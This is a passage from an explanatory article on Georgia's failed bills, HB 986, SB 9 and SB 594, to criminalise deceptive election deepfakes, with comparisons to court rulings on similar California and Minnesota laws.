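In its announcement of her testimony, the ACLU of Georgia also objected to SB 392's "inexact language" and to prior restraint, or censorship that stops speech before it occurs. The second objection is hard to reconcile with its preference for injunctions, since an injunction can stop speech before any trial. Stras considered the power to "prevent or restrain" false voting information more objectionable than the threat of punishment afterwards. He reasoned that with only 60 days to an election, even a temporary order could silence a speaker until the vote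 was over. HB 986's 90-day window raises a similar problem, although its injunctions were for media that someone was already publishing, while Minnesota's could also stop a person who merely intended to speak.

As an example of vague wording, Hunt-Blackwell later told WABE that it was unclear whether someone would be guilty if they reposted a deepfake during the 90 days that another person had made before then. Thomas said they would not be, because the crime was "to upload with the intent to deceive". His answer covers an innocent repost. But a campaign employee who knew the video was false and reposted it to fool voters might well have "published" it, and the date it was made would not have been a defense.

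Jenna Leventoff, a senior policy counsel at the ACLU, said more broadly that the First Amendment protects misinformation and disinformation because otherwise "someone has to be the arbiter of truth". Under HB 986, the government would have had to decide the narrower question of whether a real person had said or done what a recording showed. Juries answer such questions in defamation cases. But officials would still have chosen which fakes to prosecute, and a narrow definition would not have prevented them from choosing based on party.

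### Rulings in California and Minnesota

The California judge ruled on 29 August 2025 that AB 2839 discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, failed strict scrutiny and was too vague. He permanently barred the state from enforcing it against Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert. Earlier that month he had struck down AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's account of its brief discusses AB 2655.

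Minnesota's deepfake law has survived so far, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block it while Kohls and Franson's lawsuit continued. It held that Kohls could not sue because a video labelled as parody was not a deepfake under the law. Franson could sue, but she had waited 16 months to do so and had voted for the law. The court later declined to rehear the case, which the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says is on hold for possible coordination with a challenge by Musk's company, X Corp.

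X Corp. has had little success either. In December 2025 a judge denied its request for an early ruling because it had not shown that Minnesota's deepfake law could harm it, according to Weld (2025) in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. The judge rejected its argument that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, overrides the Minnesota law, but did not address the First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X Corp. amended its complaint, and the state asked the judge to dismiss the amended version too, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

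### How Georgia's text compares

| | California AB 2839 | Minnesota's deepfake law | HB 986 felony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break it | Almost anyone, with easier rules for some speakers | Anyone | People affiliated with parties, candidates or political committees |
| Test | Likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election | Intended to injure a candidate or influence the result | Intended to deceive a voter, in order to affect or confuse an election |
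| Consent of the person shown | No general exception for consent | A crime only without consent | Irrelevant |
| Satire | Allowed with a prescribed label | No written exception, but labelled parody falls outside the definition | Exempt |
| Enforcement | Civil lawsuits, including by recipients | Criminal penalties; candidates can lose office | Two to five years in prison, fines and injunctions |

HB 986 lacked some of the features that the California judge criticised. AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. Georgia's felony covered both. He also found it impossible to say what was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate, because the same clip might please one voter and offend another. HB 986 depended on what the publisher knew and intended. AB 2839 also let almost anyone who received a fake sue, a right that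 Georgia's bill did not give ordinary voters.

The narrowness of HB 986 also had drawbacks. Thomas thought limiting the felony to political organisations kept it clear of the First Amendment, but the California judge counted different rules for different speakers as a reason to apply strict scrutiny. Stras faulted Minnesota's voting-information law for not covering similar harms, and HB 986 likewise did not cover fakes by unaffiliated people. Stras also described criminal penalties as one of the least tailored ways to regulate protected speech, because they deter the most people from speaking.

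The disclosure rule raises a separate problem. The California judge held that the label AB 2839 required on satire would often fill the whole screen and "kill the joke". He cited an earlier decision against a compulsory warning that took up 20 percent of an advertisement. Georgia's 30 percent notice was larger, but it applied only to campaign advertisements, not to satire in general, and only for part of the running time. California asked for the more lenient test that courts use for campaign-finance disclosures, but the judge refused and said that strict scrutiny would apply even in that setting.

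None of these rulings would bind a court in Georgia, which belongs to a different federal circuit.

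## What became of the bill

The Senate never voted on whether to pass HB 986, so no Georgia court has had to rule on it. The offence it proposed reappeared in 2025 and again in 2026, each time in a bill that had been about something else when the Senate passed it. The House approved both bills by wide margins, but neither went any further.

### The 2024 session

Thomas and Jones filed HB 986 on 22 January 2024, and the House sent it to the Governmental Affairs Committee. A week later it moved to Jones's technology committee, according to the Georgia State Senate's *2024 Composite Status* (2024), the chamber's official record of each bill's progress. That committee approved a substitute on 16 February, and the House passed it on 22 February. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved another substitute on 18 March, after seeing the committee video.

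The Senate tabled the bill on 26 March, the second-to-last working day of the session, and did not return to it before the session ended on 28 March. The bill could not carry over to 2025 because 2024 was the second year of a two-year legislature.

The companion bill, SB 392, never left the Senate Judiciary Committee. LegiScan's *GA SB392* (2024) lists ten Republican sponsors and two Democrats, while HB 986 had only Republican sponsors.

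A tabled bill can still pass. On 26 March the Senate also tabled a bill on posting scanned ballots online, then took it up again the same day and passed it by 47 votes to 6. It did the same with at least three other House bills, but HB 986 stayed on the table.

It is unclear whether senators tabled HB 986 on its own or in a block with other bills. The National Law Review listed 33 measures that the Senate took up that day, and HB 986 is the only one without a vote beside it. The bill is missing from a separate list of 47 measures still on the table at the end of the day. This suggests that senators may have reached the bill and then set it aside individually. But the second list is incomplete, because it also leaves out HB 912 and HB 925, which the Senate's own record shows as tabled.

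No official record explains why the bill failed, and LegiScan has no Senate roll call that would show who wanted it set aside. A year later, Route Fifty attributed the failure to free-speech concerns in the Senate but didn't name any senator who had acted on them. Thomas told WABE that the General Assembly "wasn't quite ready for AI yet". The bill may also have failed for lack of time, because many other bills were waiting.

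Moore had campaigned against the bill, but there is no evidence that he stopped it. His arguments may have persuaded some colleagues, though Senate Republicans had expelled him from their caucus, which made it hard for him to organise the bill's defeat. Gooch was in a better position to do so as majority leader, and he was the only committee member to vote against the bill, but there is no evidence that he blocked it either.

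### The study committee and SB 9

On the day it tabled HB 986, the Senate also created a study committee on AI. Ross Williams reported that Ed Setzler, the Republican chair of the Senate's science and technology committee, had expected the study committee to meet after the session and plan AI legislation for the following year. John Albers, a sponsor of HB 986, became the study committee's chair. Before the 2025 session, the committee recommended an "updated Deep Fake law to include election interference, transparency and labeling".

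One of its two Democrats, Jason Esteves, told WABE that it was better to act before a fake had influenced an election. He expected deepfakes to be much more convincing by the 2026 midterms.

Albers introduced SB 9 in January 2025, but it was not an election bill. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 9* shows that the version the Senate passed prohibited distributing computer-generated obscene material depicting a child and changed the sentencing rules. The Senate approved it 46 to 9 on 4 March, according to PRIA's *Georgia SB 9* (2025), an entry on a legislation-tracking website.

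In the House, SB 9 went to the judiciary committee for criminal matters and then, on 11 March, to Jones's technology committee. By the time it reached the House floor on 27 March, a substitute had replaced everything about child abuse imagery with the election offence. Thomas presented the bill, and the House passed it 152 to 12.

### How a substitute changes a bill's subject

A substitute keeps the bill's number, sponsors and place in the process, even if the new text is about something else. If the second chamber passes a substitute, the first chamber can send the bill to the governor by accepting the new text in a single vote, without new committee hearings. If it rejects the text, the two chambers may appoint negotiators to find a compromise.

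This was useful to Thomas and Jones because the session was due to end on 4 April 2025. A new House bill would have had to pass a Senate committee and then the full Senate in about a week. SB 9 had already passed the Senate, so it needed only one more vote there. But senators would have had to approve a new crime without holding a hearing on that text.

The sponsors' names also stayed on a bill they had not agreed to support. Some of SB 9's cosponsors said nobody had told them about the change, according to *Georgia House advances bill targeting deceptive AI in political campaigns* (Tong, 2025). One cosponsor, Democratic senator Emanuel Jones, said no one had ever talked to him about election deepfakes. Thomas answered that the election measure was a companion to the effort against AI-made child abuse imagery. His answer explains why he wanted both laws, but it doesn't explain why one had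 to replace the other in SB 9.

A month earlier, the House had voted 160 to 0 to pass HB 171, which contained similar provisions on child abuse imagery, the original subject of SB 9. Tong described HB 171 as "nearly identical" to SB 9, which is true of SB 9 as the Senate passed it but not of the deepfake version.

### The 2025 debate and the Senate's answer

House votes against the bill had fallen from 22 in 2024 to 12. The main change in the text was that a first offence would be a misdemeanour. Thomas also stressed the disclosure rule, telling the House, "It's not deceptive if you put a label on it", according to Capitol Beat reporter Dave Williams.

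The 12 opponents came from both parties and objected for different reasons. Byrd, who had also opposed HB 986, called the new bill "Soviet-style control". Jasmine Clark, a Democrat from Lilburn, thought it did too little. She pointed out that a well-funded campaign could spend the other 275 days of the year publishing deceptive material about an opponent and then stop for 90 days, leaving the opponent to undo the damage.

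The 2024 election also weakened supporters' argument that Georgia urgently needed a law, because it had passed without the wave of deepfakes that many experts had predicted. Scott Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that reality "didn't match the concern". Supporters could still point to the Biden robocall, and one election did not show that deepfakes would stay rare.

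The Senate did not vote on the House's version before the 2025 session ended. This time the bill carried over to 2026, because 2025 was the first year of the legislature's two-year term. The Senate rejected the House's version on 28 January 2026, according to the Georgia State Senate's *2026 Composite Status* (2026).

The Senate gave no recorded reason for this decision either. Senators may have objected to the election offence, or to losing the bill they had passed. The House could have either dropped its version, or insisted on it and asked for negotiations, but neither had appeared in the Senate's record by 27 March 2026.

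HB 171 also stalled, despite its unanimous House vote. Georgia Recorder (2025) reported that Thomas was confident, even though a similar bill of his had failed to get a Senate vote in 2024. Senate committees approved versions of HB 171 in March 2025 and on 27 March 2026, according to PRIA's *Georgia HB 171* (2025). The last version, the Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to HB 171*, covered AI-generated material harmful to minors and longer sentences for crimes committed using AI. PRIA lists no Senate floor vote, so HB 171 seems to have died when the session ended on 2 April.

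### SB 594

The House tried again in March 2026, four months after the Collins campaign's fake video of Ossoff, once more using a bill the Senate had already passed. SB 594, as introduced, created a crime of digital identity fraud and required social media companies to evaluate complaints about it. The Senate approved the bill 50 to 1 on 6 March (PRIA, *Georgia SB 594*, 2026).

The House kept the identity-fraud crime but dropped the duty on social media companies. It then added the offence of fraudulent election interference, the disclosure rule, a ban on AI-made obscene images of children, and longer sentences for crimes committed with AI. The House passed the bill 159 to 6 on 25 March. The small number of opponents is weak evidence of growing support for the election offence, because a vote against the bill was also a vote against the ban on AI-made obscene images of children.

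The Senate had eight days to accept the House's version but did not vote on it. BillTrack50's *GA SB594* (2026) lists the bill as dead on 2 April, with House passage as its last action. The proposed identity-fraud crime also failed, although all but one of the senators voting had supported it less than a month earlier.

Thomas's explanation for the 2024 failure fits the later failures less well. By 2026 the Senate had passed SB 9 in its original form, so senators were willing to create at least some AI crimes, but they had not voted to make election deepfakes a crime.

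### How the text changed

The 2026 version of the election offence was milder than HB 986 in most respects. Some of the changes had already appeared in the Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to SB 9*, and others were new in its *Substitute to SB 594*.

| | HB 986, Senate substitute (2024) | SB 9, House substitute (2025) | SB 594, House substitute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offence | Felony, two to five years | Misdemeanour | Misdemeanour |
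| Later offences | Felony, two to five years | Felony, two to five years | Felony, two to five years |
| Who could commit it | Employees, staff and "similarly affiliated" people | Same as 2024 | Employees, staff and "similarly paid affiliated" people |
| Who had to follow the disclosure rule | Apparently anyone making a campaign advertisement | Only the people covered by the offence | Only the people covered by the offence |
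| Height of the notice | 30 percent of the picture | 30 percent | 25 percent |
| What the notice had to contain | Sponsors, people impersonated, a warning that events may not have happened, and use of AI | Same as 2024 | Use of AI |

Adding the word "paid" answered one of Staples's objections, that "affiliated" might cover volunteers and activists. But it may also have excluded candidates, who usually draw no salary from their own campaigns. A candidate who personally uploaded a fake could have argued that the offence applied only to people on the payroll.

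The shorter notice would have made the disclosure rule much easier to follow. It could have been a single sentence of eight or ten words, which would take about four seconds to read in a radio advertisement. Voters would have learned less, because the notice no longer had to say whose voice or face the campaign had copied.

The mistaken reference to "such referendum" survived every rewriting.

### Heavier penalties elsewhere in SB 594

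Another part of SB 594 required judges to impose six to 12 months of confinement for certain misdemeanours, including fraudulent election interference, if the defendant had knowingly used AI to commit them. Because most deepfakes involve AI, a campaign worker convicted for the first time could still have faced at least six months in custody, even with the offence reduced to a misdemeanour.

However, the list cited section 21-2-604 of the Georgia code, which already covers a different crime, soliciting election fraud. The new offence was in section 21-2-605. A prosecutor could have argued that the offence's name made the intention clear, while a defence lawyer could have argued that a court should not lengthen a sentence because of a wrong citation.

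The identity-fraud crime would have applied to anyone who used a Georgia resident's identity on social media without consent to mimic that person, intending to deceive, cause harm or commit fraud. It had no 90-day window and did not require the offender to work for a campaign. The penalty would have been far more severe, at one to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $500,000, or both.

This would have applied to people whom HB 986 did not cover. An unaffiliated prankster could have committed digital identity fraud by posting the clip of the fake Moore announcing a run for Congress, with Moore's name and photograph and without the notice, if the aim was to deceive people.

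Unlike HB 986, the new crime also made consent matter. The exception in the disclosure rule overrode only the election offence, so a labelled fake might still have been illegal under the new crime if its maker intended to "cause harm", a phrase the bill did not define. Attack advertisements nearly always aim to harm a candidate's chances. Under the bill, courts could not apply the crime in a way that infringed free speech, which would have given a campaign a defence, but there was no specific exemption for satire or labelled advertisements.

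### Georgia after the 2026 session

Some websites wrongly describe SB 9 as law. The legal tracker ungovr lists it as enacted, and Recording Law's *Georgia AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026) reports that the state has enacted a law on political deepfakes. PRIA labels SB 9 "Passed", although its own timeline ends with the Senate's disagreement. AGORA's *Georgia SB 9 (Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, correctly lists the bill as not enacted, based on a copy from 8 April 2026.

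Both chambers passed a bill numbered SB 9, but the Senate's version was about child abuse imagery and the House's was about elections. A bill becomes law only if both chambers agree on the same text.

SB 594 would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, in time for the 90 days before the November general election. Its failure left Georgia without the offence for the midterms, which Esteves had wanted to prepare for. Bills from the 2025-2026 legislature cannot carry over to the next one, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill in 2027.

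Other states have moved faster. Five had laws on election deepfakes in early 2024, and in March 2025 Thomas cited at least 21. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, an announcement by an advocacy group that supports such laws, later counted Maryland as the 30th. The three counts may use different criteria, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it.

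Moore eventually ran for the 14th district seat and lost. Under any version of the bill, his real candidacy would not have made it legal to pass off the fake announcement as genuine, because he had never spoken the words.
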